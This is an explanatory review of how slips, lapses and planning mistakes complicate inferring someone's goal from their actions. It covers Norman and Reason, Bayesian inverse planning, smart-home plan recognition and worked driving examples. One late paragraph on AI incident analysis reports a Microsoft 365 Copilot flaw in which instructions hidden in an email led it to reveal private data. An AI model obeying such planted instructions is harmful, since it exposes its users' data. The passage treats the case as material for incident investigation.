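# Telling Slips, Lapses and Planning Mistakes Apart When Inferring Someone's Goal

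## Kinds of human error and how observers infer goals

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Errors make this harder because when an action does not serve the goal a person seems to have, the action alone may not show whether the person made an error or the observer guessed the wrong goal. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, for example, imagines driving from his university to the fish store along a route almost identical to his usual way home. He misses the one turn that matters and ends up at home without any fish.

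Suppose a neighbour watches the car the whole way. The driver is the agent, the person or system whose behaviour someone is watching. The neighbour is the observer, the person or model that has to infer the agent's goal from that behaviour. The car's route fits at least four explanations. The simplest is that the driver wanted to go home. He may instead have wanted fish but driven past the turn out of habit, or forgotten about the fish ten minutes earlier. Or he may have wrongly believed that his usual road ran past the store, and driven exactly as he planned.

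### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Norman, a psychologist, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He explained slips using schemas, organised units of memory that can direct a sequence of movements. A parent schema corresponds to the intention ("drive home"), and it activates child schemas for the parts, such as braking or following the route. Each schema has a level of activation and a set of conditions that trigger it. The more active a schema is, the less closely the situation has to match its conditions to trigger it. Skilled people only have to specify the top level and the rest mostly runs automatically, which is why a driver can hold a conversation.

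The trip to the fish store needs an extra schema for the turn, and that schema has to be active enough at the right junction. If it has faded by then, the better-learned sequence continues. This fits what Norman calls a capture error, a slip in which a familiar routine takes over from a similar, less practised one. His classic example comes from William James, who wrote of absent-minded people going to their bedroom to dress for dinner and ending up in bed. Capture errors can also be fatal. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason describes a bus driver in Wales who in 1982 took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died.

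Reason had published his own definitions in 1990, which the University of New Mexico's online course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes. Slips and lapses come from a failure in carrying out a sequence of actions or in storing it in memory. Mistakes come from faulty judgement or inference, either in choosing an objective or in working out how to reach it. The later chapter turns this into a series of questions, starting with whether the person intended to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error was a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned and still failed, the fault probably lay in the plan.

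Reason illustrates these kinds of error with medical examples. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems makes a mistake, even though he or she acts exactly as intended.

A slip is an action that departs from what the agent intended at that moment, though the plan was sound. A lapse is a failure of memory during a task, such as skipping a step or losing track of the intention. In a planning mistake, the agent acts as intended, but the plan does not suit the goal. These are the simplest cases, but under Reason's 1990 wording a person can also make an error while carrying out a bad plan, and then both labels apply.

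Norman and Reason classify some errors differently. One of Norman's informants stood staring into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there. Norman calls this a slip because the intention lost its activation while the behaviour continued to its next natural stopping point. Reason uses almost the same scene as an example of a memory failure, which he classes as a lapse. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, overlooks this disagreement by crediting both men with a single three-part scheme. In her useful summary of the scheme, mistakes arise in planning, lapses in storage and slips in execution.

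Reason's distinction between slips and lapses is useful to an observer. An agent who slips usually still has the original intention and may well notice the error and correct it. In a lapse, the agent may temporarily forget the intention, so their next actions can seem to serve a different goal or none at all.

Norman and Reason also treat badly chosen goals differently. Norman takes the intention as given and excludes errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems from his classification of slips. Reason's mistakes include choosing a wrong objective as well as choosing the wrong means to a goal. The wrong means are what make a goal hard for an observer to infer. When someone pursues an unwise goal competently, the observer can identify it correctly without judging whether it was sensible.

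Some errors are hard to classify in either scheme. Norman counts mode errors as slips, such as when someone types text into an editor that is waiting for commands. The person meant to type those words and typed them correctly, but misread the situation. By Reason's questions, that looks like a mistake, although he classifies misread signals under slips and lapses.

### Bayes' rule for goals

A classification of errors does not tell the neighbour how strongly to believe in the fish. For that, cognitive scientists use Bayes' rule, which prescribes how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. The observer starts with a list of goals the agent might have and gives each a prior, its probability before anything happens. Perhaps the driver goes straight home on most evenings and stops for fish on a few. Each goal then gets a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if the agent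 had that goal. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the observer's probabilities over goals after seeing the behaviour:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the product for every goal on the list, then divides each by their total so that the results add up to one. Behaviour changes the observer's beliefs only if it is more probable under some goals than others. If there are two equally probable goals and the behaviour is three times as probable under the first, the probability of the first rises to three quarters. Most of the drive is therefore no evidence, because a driver who wants fish and a driver who wants to be home do the same things until the turn, where the routes separate and the driver's choice becomes evidence of the goal.

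The likelihood is the hard part to specify, because we have no data on how often drivers looking for fish take each road. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, introduced the founding model in this line of work. They derived the likelihood by assuming that agents are roughly rational and tend to take efficient routes to their goals. Given a map and a goal, one can compute which moves an efficient agent would make. Inverse planning repeats this computation for every candidate goal and compares the results with what the agent actually did.

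Their opening example is a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically on her way to wherever she is going, which would be an error. There is no error if she has changed her mind, or if she has just posted a letter, unseen by the observer, and is heading to her next errand.

### One setting for noise

Real agents do not always take the best route, and a model that gave every inefficient move a probability of zero would collapse at the first stumble. The observer needs an error model, a set of assumptions about which errors agents make and how often. Baker and colleagues used a very simple one, now usually called the Boltzmann model:

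$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, *g* is the goal and *a* is one of the available actions. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking that action and then continuing towards the goal. If each step has a reward of −1, this value is minus the expected number of steps to the goal when starting with that action. The denominator sums over all the available actions so that the probabilities add up to one.

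The parameter β sets how noisy the agent's choices are. At zero, the agent picks among the available actions at random, whatever the goal. As β rises, the agent chooses the best action more often, and at very high β it almost always does. Between these extremes, an action becomes exponentially less likely the worse it serves the goal. With β at 1, a move that takes one step more than the best move is about 37 per cent as probable as the best, and one that takes two steps more is about 14 per cent as probable.

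To get the likelihood of a whole path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid g) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

This treats every wrong step as a separate error. Under the hypothesis that the driver wants fish, passing the turn is one error and each further street towards home is another, so the hypothesis becomes less probable with each one. In a capture error, however, the single failure at the junction explains the rest of the drive.

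The exponential penalty also fits slips poorly. It makes errors rarer the more serious their consequences, whereas Reason insists that the outcome of an error depends largely on circumstances, not on its psychological causes. The same sort of slip that is mildly embarrassing when someone switches on the kettle instead of the toaster can contribute to a disaster at the controls of a nuclear power plant. People may take more care when they know the stakes are high, but the physician who wrote 5 for 0.5 did not weigh the harm of a larger dose before writing.

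In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues tested how well the model matches human judgement. They showed 16 people a dot moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals, stopped the animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. They then compared these ratings with three versions of the model. The version with a single fixed goal, which has to treat all inefficiency as noise, correlated with people's ratings at 0.82. A version in which the agent could change goals along the way reached 0.97, and one that allowed a subgoal, such as a stop on the way, reached 0.93.

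Those totals are weaker evidence than they look, because a crude rule based only on the dot's latest movement scored 0.96. Trials in which the latest movement was ambiguous but the earlier path was not are more telling. In these, the dot had gone around a wall that had a gap in it, whereas an agent heading for goal B would have gone through the gap. People rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The changing-goal version matched these ratings, while the crude rule rated the two goals about equally likely.

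The best-fitting noise setting also depended on whether the model allowed the goal to change. With a fixed goal, the best fit was β = 0.5, which implies a very erratic agent. When the goal could change, it was β = 2.0, even though the dots and the raters were the same. So β partly reflects whatever the model can't otherwise explain, and it would be rash to treat it as a measure of how error-prone the agent is.

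Allowing richer goals is risky because a long enough list of subgoals can account for any path. Baker and colleagues discuss a person who usually goes fairly directly home from work. A small detour one evening could be noise or a stop at the market. If the person regularly goes a few blocks out of the way at the same spot and time of day, shopping becomes the better explanation. When complicated goals start with lower priors, Bayes' rule favors the extra stop only if it makes the path much more probable. In a further experiment, people predicted an agent's next route from its earlier ones. Their answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the subgoal model's predictions and −0.03 with the fixed-goal model's.

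All these refinements concern what the agent might want. The parameter β still accounts for any behavior the goals don't explain, whether the agent's hand slipped, its memory failed or its plan was bad.

### From goal to plan to action

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, break the process into steps. The agent has a goal, makes a plan for it and takes an action from the plan. The action changes the state of the world, and the observer sees the result.

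People can make errors in their goals, plans or actions. In goal confusion, a person temporarily pursues a garbled version of the intended goal. For example, someone spelling "fiery" with lettered blocks may have "firey" in mind and arrange the blocks exactly as planned. A person makes a planning error when they look only a few steps ahead and leave the house without thinking of the keys, and an action error when they drop a block or walk a step too far. As Alanqary and colleagues point out, the Boltzmann model accounts for mistaken actions but not for mistaken goals or plans. It computes values over every possible situation, so its imaginary agent always knows the best route but sometimes fails to take it.

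This chain has no separate link for lapses. Reason lists a stage between planning and execution in which the intention is held in memory until the right time and place, and the driver can forget the fish at that stage. He also adds a monitoring stage, in which the person occasionally checks that things are going as intended. A step may be missing because the person never saw the need for it, forgot it, or skipped it while acting, and the monitoring check may also have failed to catch the omission.

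The observer therefore has two unknowns, the goal *g* and the kind of error *e*, where "no error" is one of the possibilities. The probability of a goal is a sum over all the ways the agent might have gone wrong, or not, while pursuing it:

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{e} P(g, e \mid \text{actions})$$

Knowing what someone wants may not tell an observer what kind of error they made, or vice versa. Alanqary and colleagues describe someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys, which looks like a mistaken action. If the same person gets as far as the bus stop before turning back, a mistaken plan is more likely. The goal can be the same in both cases. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of a wrong figure in an expenses spreadsheet. The claimant may have wanted to enter the correct amount but hit the wrong key, which is a slip, or picked up the wrong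 receipts, which is a mistake. Or the claimant may have wanted more money and typed exactly the number intended. An auditor has to find out which goal the claimant had, but the difference between the wrong key and the wrong receipts matters more to a keypad designer.

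## What records of real errors show

Psychologists who study everyday errors have mostly relied on people's own reports. They had people write down both what they meant to do and what they did, because an error is a mismatch between the two and an observer sees only the action.

### Collected incidents and diaries

Norman based his classification of slips on roughly 1,000 incidents. About 200 came from his own collection, and the rest came from Reason's publications, accident reports, a book on pilot error and an older collection of pilots' errors. He wanted the person who slipped, or a witness, to write each slip down at once, including the person's thoughts at the time and how anyone came to notice the error. Not all the borrowed records met this standard.

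Norman deliberately gave no percentages because observers choose what they write down, it can be hard to say what counts as an error, and he was trying to collect every form of slip rather than count them. He thought measuring frequencies would probably require filming long stretches of behaviour and examining the tapes closely.

In a few of his incidents, a second person had to work out the goal behind a slip. Someone saw a companion cutting loose threads with scissors that both had agreed to keep for trimming hair, and protested, but called them a hair comb. The companion understood, apologised and fetched another pair. In another case, a driver wanted the passenger-side mirror adjusted but asked for the window. The passenger spent several rounds of conversation trying to find out what the window needed, while the driver kept repeating the request without noticing the wrong word. The first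 slip was easy to notice because scissors are obviously not a comb. But a driver might well want a window adjusted, so the passenger had no reason to look for another meaning.

*Inducing Slips of Action* (Clark, 2007) describes two of the diary studies Reason used to collect his incidents. In the first, 35 volunteers noted the time and circumstances of every occasion when their actions departed from their intentions, 433 in all. In the second, 63 volunteers also answered questions about their mental and physical state and their surroundings. Slips were most common in well-practised activities, which many people said they had been doing largely automatically. They peaked just before noon and between five and seven o'clock, when people were busiest.

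The diarists repeated steps they had already done, acted on the wrong object, added an action that did not belong, or left out a necessary one. Apart from the omissions, the slips resembled actions that would have been fine in other circumstances. Clark's example is putting cream in the coffee of a guest who drinks it black, which looks normal to an onlooker who doesn't know the guest's tastes.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intrusions by a strong habit, which are essentially Norman's capture errors. The person has usually followed the habit often and recently, with similar objects or in a similar place. One person leaving a library approached the turnstile and took out a wallet as if to pay. The British Academy's *James Reason*, a memoir of the psychologist, gives the example of someone struggling to open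 a friend's door with their own key. A passer-by might well assume that the person lived there.

In the Boltzmann model of errors, the probability of a wrong action depends only on how badly it serves the goal, so two wrong turns that serve it equally badly are equally probable. Reason's work suggests that a driver is much more likely to turn by mistake towards home than towards a street he has never visited. An observer who knows someone's routines can therefore anticipate many of their slips, but those same slips look like the competent pursuit of a different goal.

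Diaries might exaggerate the pattern, since an odd intrusion is more interesting to report than a fumble. Clark, however, produced slips in a laboratory. She used arrows to teach 30 undergraduates a sequence of hand movements, then changed some of the arrows. The students made many slips, especially when the change required a different movement goal, and Clark concluded that they had been unable to abandon the movement they expected to make. A trade-off between speed and accuracy could not explain the slips. The students who slipped more often also reported more attention failures in daily life.

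Psychologists are less sure where in a task slips tend to happen. Reason found that most of his diarists' slips came at points where the person had to decide what to do next, such as whether the coffee still needed sugar. Clark contrasts this with an experiment in which Botvinick and Bylsma had people make fifty cups of coffee and sometimes interrupted them. Interruptions in the middle of a step were more disruptive than interruptions near its end, even though the later ones came closer to the next decision.

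### How people catch their own errors

Norman's informants noticed their slips at different moments. One stopped just before pouring tea into an open tomato can next to the cup. Another poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and realised her mistake only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice.

Norman explained such differences by the level at which people monitor themselves. A person cannot directly compare an abstract intention, such as "drive home", with an arm movement, such as turning a steering wheel, so Norman proposed separate checks at each level. The driver who kept saying "window" may have been checking the pronunciation, which was correct. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no action to check. If the person has also forgotten the intention, both they and an onlooker have little evidence that anything was omitted.

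Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, studied how people discover their own errors, using a diary collection of nearly 600 errors that ranged from clumsy movements to memory lapses and errors of judgement. She found three broad ways. People may notice something wrong with the action itself, notice something wrong with its outcome, or find that they can't continue, as when someone tries the wrong key in a lock.

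Alexander cites figures from Sellen's 1990 account of a study in which 75 people reported their errors throughout the day. Of all the errors, 39.5 per cent were detected from the outcome, 11.2 per cent from the action itself, 7.6 per cent through physical constraints and 15.6 per cent through another person's intervention. The remaining quarter or so were lapses. Sellen treated these separately because people discover them when something reminds them of what they meant to do, which she considered a fundamentally different process.

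These shares cover only the errors that someone noticed. Experimenters can find the others if they know the right answer, and Alexander describes two studies of this kind. Allwood had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. They caught 87 per cent of their execution errors, which resemble slips, but only 52 per cent of their errors in choosing a method, which resemble mistakes. Rizzo and colleagues found a less consistent difference when 16 people worked with a database. In one condition, people missed 32 per cent of the mistakes they made when reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 5 per cent of their slips and lapses. In the other condition, the figures were 18 and 16 per cent, so people missed slips and lapses almost as often as these mistakes.

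Alexander analysed incidents that pilots had reported to an aviation safety database. Most involved lapses or mistakes, and most of those required air traffic control to intervene. Few involved slips. She suggests that pilots usually correct a slip before it creates a situation worth reporting. That is plausible, but if she is right, we can't use the reports to estimate how common slips are in a cockpit.

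A 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander also recounts, shows how much self-reports can miss. An observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving out medication. The nurses noticed none of them, even though one nurse made eight. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports. Omitted doses made up 37 per cent of the observed errors, which fits Reason's view that omissions are the most common type of error. If Reason's figure of 40 per cent for habit intrusions rests on self-reports, it describes the slips that people notice, so it wouldn't be a suitable base rate for an observer.

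Still, these studies suggest that timing can help an observer tell slips from other errors. People often correct a slip within moments, while a lapse or a mistake is more likely to continue until someone else intervenes.

### An error or a second activity?

A diarist knows what he or she intended, but the software in homes designed to assist people with Alzheimer's disease has only sensor readings. It compares the person's actions with a library of known activities and tries to identify the one under way, which computer scientists call plan recognition. Much of the earlier work on plan recognition assumed that the person acts rationally.

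Roy (2007), in *Un modèle hybride de reconnaissance de plans pour les patients Alzheimer*, argued that this assumption fails for such residents, and that without it an unexpected action is ambiguous. The person may have made an error in the current activity or started a second activity alongside it, and people with early Alzheimer's disease do both. Software that treats every unexpected action as a new activity will miss the moments when the person needs help, while software that treats every one as an error will interrupt people who are managing well.

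In Roy's example, Pierre boils water, which fits both making tea and cooking pasta. Suppose tea is the favoured guess. Pierre then puts pasta in the water, which is not a step in making tea. The program combines pairs of activities that fit its observations so far to create hypotheses that are not in its library. Under one, Pierre was making tea and switched to cooking pasta in error. Under another, he is doing both, with the steps interleaved.

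To choose between them, the program uses a history of how often the person carries out each activity, how often they make errors in it, and how often they interleave it with something else. From these frequencies it calculates a probability range for each hypothesis. If the range for the error is higher overall, the home may offer help, such as suggesting that Pierre turn off the stove. Roy prefers a suggestion to switching the stove off automatically, because taking over a patient's tasks can contribute to their decline.

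The actions are the same under both hypotheses, so the program has to rely mostly on the person's history to choose between them. The more errors a person has made, the more likely the program is to misclassify a sensible decision to cook pasta as another error.

Roy tested the program on 20 simulated kitchen scenarios, in which the person always set out to bake a cake. Seventeen scenarios each contained one error taken from a study of 106 people with Alzheimer's disease who carried out a cooking task for their therapists. In the other three, the person poured a glass of milk while baking. The library held ten activities made up of forty basic actions, and Roy modelled the frequencies on a separate study of 51 people with dementia.

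The program counted as successful if it generated the right hypothesis before the scenario ended. It did so for almost all the interleaved activities and for errors such as forgetting to mix the ingredients. It succeeded in close to 70 per cent of scenarios with steps done in the wrong order and 50 per cent of those with unsafe actions, such as taking a dish from the oven without gloves. It anticipated a quarter of the cases in which the person did not finish properly, and none in which they failed to start or used the wrong utensil. There were few scenarios of each kind, and together these percentages amount to about 11 successes out of 20.

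Roy traced some of the failures to the assumption that the first action is always correct and serves the person's real goal. If the person starts with a step that belongs later, the program begins from the wrong place. A more basic problem is that the test checked only whether the right explanation was on the program's list, not how well the program could pick it out. In the tea and pasta example, the program generated 22 combined hypotheses, and a helper would need to know which one to believe.

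A later version came closer to testing this. In *Possibilistic Behavior Recognition in Smart Homes for Cognitive Assistance*, Roy, Giroux and colleagues replaced probabilities with possibility theory, which allows an error and a normal activity both to be fully possible when the evidence is thin. The new system also considered how long people usually leave between steps. Six actors performed a mealtime scenario in a laboratory fitted with sensors, and the researchers selected 40 runs, 10 correct and 30 with errors.

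The system's leading hypotheses were right for 80 per cent of the correct runs and 56.7 per cent of the erroneous ones. To be right about an erroneous run, it also had to identify any activities that the actor had carried out properly. When the researchers scored only whether it detected an error, it succeeded in all 30 erroneous runs and overall accuracy rose to 95 per cent, but a system that called every run an error would have scored 75 per cent. The system also misjudged two of the ten correct runs. In a real home, where most meals presumably go well, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones.

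Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish between types of error. Many of the erroneous runs mixed several types, and actors performed the errors deliberately, so the recordings can't show whether real slips and lapses unfold differently.

### Recording thoughts alongside actions

When actions are ambiguous, researchers can ask people to think aloud as they act. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players see a coloured grid, press keys or click, and have to discover both the rules and the goal. The researchers point out that a player who keeps pushing an object could be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a false belief, and the key presses would be the same in each case.

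The researchers recruited participants online and asked them to talk continuously while playing, with a reminder after about ten seconds of silence. The dataset contains 144 trajectories, or complete records of a game, from 64 people, with a total of 136,876 actions matched to speech. It also includes 250 public trajectories from language-model agents on the same 25 games. Of these, 150 are from models with a harness, which is software added to help with tasks such as memory and planning.

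Liu and colleagues labelled three kinds of error. A player makes a mechanism error by accepting a false belief about the game's rules; a guess they are still testing does not count. A planning failure is an attempt that does not achieve a stated goal or subgoal. An execution error is an input that differs from what the player intended, such as a click just outside a button. The counts below cover all the human trajectories and 119 successful trajectories from models with a harness.

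| Kind of error | People: found | People: later corrected | Models: found | Models: later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the rules | 15 | 11 (73%) | 593 | 451 (76%) |
| Planning failure | 1,002 | 916 (91%) | 822 | 728 (89%) |
| Execution error | 136 | 134 (99%) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Unlike diaries, this dataset records the total number of actions, so error rates can be calculated. People made about one confirmed execution error per thousand actions, though they may have slipped at other times without saying anything that revealed it. They corrected almost all the errors the researchers found, which agrees with the earlier evidence on slips. However, the correction rates for people are probably too high for all three kinds of error, because the dataset includes only completed games, and players who never saw what was wrong with their plan would often have given up.

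Failed plans far outnumber execution errors here, while Norman's and Reason's collections consist mostly of slips, partly because both researchers were looking for them. The tasks also differ, since habits intrude on familiar routines and nobody has a routine for a game with unknown rules. An observer's error model should therefore depend on how familiar the task is to the agent, instead of using one error rate for every situation.

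The planning failures also include more than planning mistakes in the sense used so far. In one game, a player decided to position an orange object before moving a yellow one, then found that moving the yellow one shifted the orange one too. The plan was reasonable given what the player knew, but it failed because the player had not yet learned a rule, which puts it close to the first kind of error. There is no category for lapses, so forgetting a step would have to count under another heading.

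Players sometimes had no definite goal. On 57 occasions people did not know what the level required, though on 36 of those they had at least one possible goal in mind. Even players with a goal often acted to gather information. The researchers classed 9.1 per cent of human actions as gathering information and another 28.4 per cent as both gathering information and pursuing a goal. An action that does not advance the apparent goal may therefore be an experiment rather than an error or a sign of a different goal.

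The low number of false beliefs recorded among people may be an undercount, since players don't say everything they think. On 79 occasions they said they did not understand a rule but offered no explanation, and the researchers counted these separately. Models with a harness often write their conclusions in notes or code, where false ones are easy to spot, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may account for part of the difference between models and people. The models' seven execution errors are also hard to compare with the human figure, because confirming an execution error requires evidence of what the agent meant to do.

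A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They found that the labels were correct in 30 of 30 cases for when a game's mechanism came into play, 97 of 100 for when a player first understood it, and 30 of 30 for the purpose of an action. They report no such check for the error labels, although they used the game's source code, the players' statements and the observed results to establish each error. The counts in the table are therefore less certain than the figures for purposes.

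Investigators of accidents involving AI agents may need similar records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose borrowing categories from research on human error to sort agents' failures into those of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. A coding assistant might overlook part of a program, misunderstand what a subscription involves, choose a risky way to collect card details, or choose a sound method but write the code badly. The researchers do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does, and they warn that its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

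One case that Ezell and colleagues discuss is a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Attackers could make it reveal private data by hiding instructions in an email. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public account fits both explanations, and Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to narrow down the cause.

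## How each kind of error changes the inferred goal

All the probabilities in the worked examples here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often drivers forget to stop for fish. Suppose the neighbour watching the car starts out 70 per cent confident that the driver is going to the fish store and 30 per cent confident that he is going home. At each junction, the driver can take the road towards the store, the road towards home or a third road that leads to neither, or he can make a U-turn. He does what he intends with probability 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is split equally among the other three actions, so each has a probability of 1 in 60.

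Alanqary and colleagues use the same rule for slips in their model. They tried several error rates, and the lowest, 5 per cent, best fit people's judgements in both tasks.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the ratio of one probability to the other. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{fish}\mid a)}{P(\text{home}\mid a)}=\frac{P(\text{fish})}{P(\text{home})}\times\frac{P(a\mid\text{fish})}{P(a\mid\text{home})}$$

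The odds start at 7 to 3 in favour of fish. An action that is correct for one goal and a slip for the other is 0.95 ÷ (1/60) = 57 times as probable under the first goal, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that goal by 57.

### A slip at the junction

At the junction where the routes to the fish store and home separate, the driver takes the road home. If he wants fish, he has slipped. He is 57 times as likely to take this road if he means to go home, so the odds in favour of the fish store fall from 7:3 to 7:171. Its probability drops from 70 per cent to 7/178, about 4 per cent.

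Now suppose he makes a U-turn straight away. A driver who wants fish would intend this, while a driver going home would do it only by a slip, so the odds of fish rise by a factor of 57, back to 7 to 3. The neighbour is again 70 per cent confident of fish, as before the junction. Whichever goal the driver has, he has made one intended move and one slip. The neighbour doesn't yet know which was the slip, but the driver's next move settles it. If he continues towards the store, the probability of fish rises above 99 per cent.

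Some slips are no evidence of which goal someone has, because they are equally likely under each. If the driver had taken the third road, he would have been wrong under both goals, with the same 1 in 60 chance, so the odds would have stayed at 7 to 3.

These results depend on the assumption that all wrong actions are equally likely, which is a poor description of a man on his usual way home. Suppose that habit gives a driver who wants fish a 20 per cent chance of taking the familiar road. This is a capture error, and it makes the wrong turn much weaker evidence:

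$$\frac{0.7\times0.20}{0.7\times0.20+0.3\times0.95}=\frac{0.14}{0.425}\approx 33\%$$

If he then turns round at once, the probability of fish is about 97 per cent:

$$\frac{0.14\times0.95}{0.14\times0.95+0.285\times\frac{1}{60}}=\frac{0.133}{0.13775}\approx 97\%$$

The U-turn now raises the probability well above its starting point because one goal requires a common error, taking a familiar road by mistake, while the other requires a rare one, turning round by mistake.

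The Boltzmann model, with its single noise setting β, can't naturally represent this. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary with the situation, so that an agent can be more error-prone in some places than in others. That would help with a confusing junction, but not with a habit, which misleads the fish buyer while making the homeward driver more reliable. Suppose that β is low enough at this junction to give the fish buyer a 20 per cent chance of wrongly turning towards home. If the other two wrong actions are equally bad, they also get 20 per cent each, leaving 40 per cent for the right one. The model would make a driver going home just as erratic there, so after seeing the turn towards home, an observer would put the probability of fish at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.12), or 54 per cent, instead of 33.

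In the Boltzmann model, an error is less likely the more steps it adds. With β at 1, a wrong turn that adds ten steps to the journey is about 22,000 times less likely than the right turn. Under the slip rule, the same wrong turn still has a 1 in 60 chance.

### Forgetting the fish

Suppose instead that the driver doesn't turn round and takes the road home at three junctions in a row. If slips are the only possible errors, a driver who wants fish must have slipped three separate times. The odds are 7 to 3 × 57³, or 7 to 555,579, so the neighbour would put the probability that the driver wanted fish at about 1 in 80,000.

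A lapse makes the three turns much less surprising, because one failure of memory can cause them all. Let *f* be the chance that a driver who wants fish has forgotten it by the first junction, and *r* the chance that he remembers before each later step. Until he remembers, he drives as if he were going home. After *n* steps along the home route, the likelihood ratio between this explanation and a real intention to go home is:

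$$\frac{P(n\text{ steps home}\mid\text{fish, forgotten})}{P(n\text{ steps home}\mid\text{home})}=f\,(1-r)^{\,n-1}$$

The 0.95 for each correctly executed step appears in both likelihoods and cancels. With a 5 per cent chance of forgetting and a 20 per cent chance of remembering at each step, the likelihood ratio after three steps is 0.05 × 0.8², or 0.032. The odds are then 7 × 0.032 to 3, or 0.224 to 3, so the fish store has a probability of about 7 per cent.

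Each additional street now reduces the odds that the driver meant to buy fish by only a fifth. After ten streets, the probability is still about 1.5 per cent. If he had no chance of remembering, it would stay at about 10 per cent however far he drove, because having completely forgotten the errand, he would drive home just as if he had never had one.

If he makes a U-turn after the third street, a driver who wanted fish must have remembered it and then turned as intended, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19. A driver going home would have to slip, with a chance of 1 in 60. The ratio is 11.4, so the odds become 0.224 × 11.4 to 3, or about 2.55 to 3, and the probability of fish rises to about 46 per cent. (This counts only the simplest sequence, in which he forgets, drives three streets, remembers and turns. Adding rarer combinations of lapses and slips raises the figure to about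 48.)

The neighbour is less confident that the goal is fish than before the drive, even though the driver has apparently corrected himself. This is because the combined probability of forgetting, staying forgetful for two more steps and remembering at that moment is 0.64 per cent, less than the chance of a single accidental U-turn. One more step back towards the store raises the probability of fish to about 98 per cent.

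The same formula works for a habit that keeps control after the junction. In one slip that Norman quotes from Reason's collection, a person meant to get the car out but stopped in the back porch to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden. If the chance that habit takes over is 20 per cent instead of 5, and the driver has the same 20 per cent chance of noticing at each step, the probability that the goal is fish is still 23 per cent after three streets and rises to 77 per cent after the U-turn.

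*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) points out that the standard Boltzmann model assumes an agent's next action is independent of its past actions, given its current situation and goal. In the paper's example, a person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The model still predicts route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan replace this model with a probability distribution over policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Four days on route A then make it more likely that the person's policy is to take route A.

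This handles people who are consistently inefficient, but a lapse begins and ends within a single journey. The driver who forgets his errand and then remembers it behaves differently on the same road because his memory has changed. To represent that, the observer must track at each step whether he still remembers the errand.

Memory failures are common enough to warrant their own probability. *Why do we forget?*, a study of everyday failures to carry out intentions, reports that previous research found about half of all daily cognitive failures concern things people meant to do in the future. It also questions the assumption that people must have forgotten any intention they did not carry out. The driver might have remembered the fish but decided he was too tired. In that case his goal changed, and the neighbour would be wrong to count the drive home as a lapse.

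### Wasting the key

An agent that makes a planning mistake can do everything it intended and still make its goal impossible to reach. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a maze in which an agent wants one of several coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once.

In a simplified version, the observer considers two gems equally likely goals. The red gem is behind two locked doors. The agent has one key, and two more keys lie in a locked side room. To get the red gem, the agent should first open the side room and collect those two keys. The yellow gem is in the open and needs no key. The agent uses its key on the first door to the red gem and gets stuck at the second.

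If agents always plan soundly but sometimes slip, opening that door was a slip under either goal. An agent that wanted the red gem should have gone to the side room, and one that wanted the yellow gem should have walked straight to that gem. With four possible actions as before, opening the door has a probability of 1 in 60 under both goals, so the probability that the agent wanted the red gem stays at 50 per cent. This is unsatisfying because the agent seems to have been trying to reach the red gem.

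Suppose now that 30 per cent of agents look only a few steps ahead. An agent of this kind that wants the red gem heads for the nearest door between itself and the gem, and opens it with probability 0.95. The other 70 per cent open it only by a slip:

$$P(\text{open door}\mid\text{red})=0.3\times0.95+0.7\times\tfrac{1}{60}\approx0.297$$

Short planning doesn't hinder an agent that wants the yellow gem, because nothing blocks its path. Such an agent opens the door only by a slip, with probability 1/60, or about 0.017. The probability that the agent wants the red gem is therefore 0.297/(0.297 + 0.017), or about 95 per cent.

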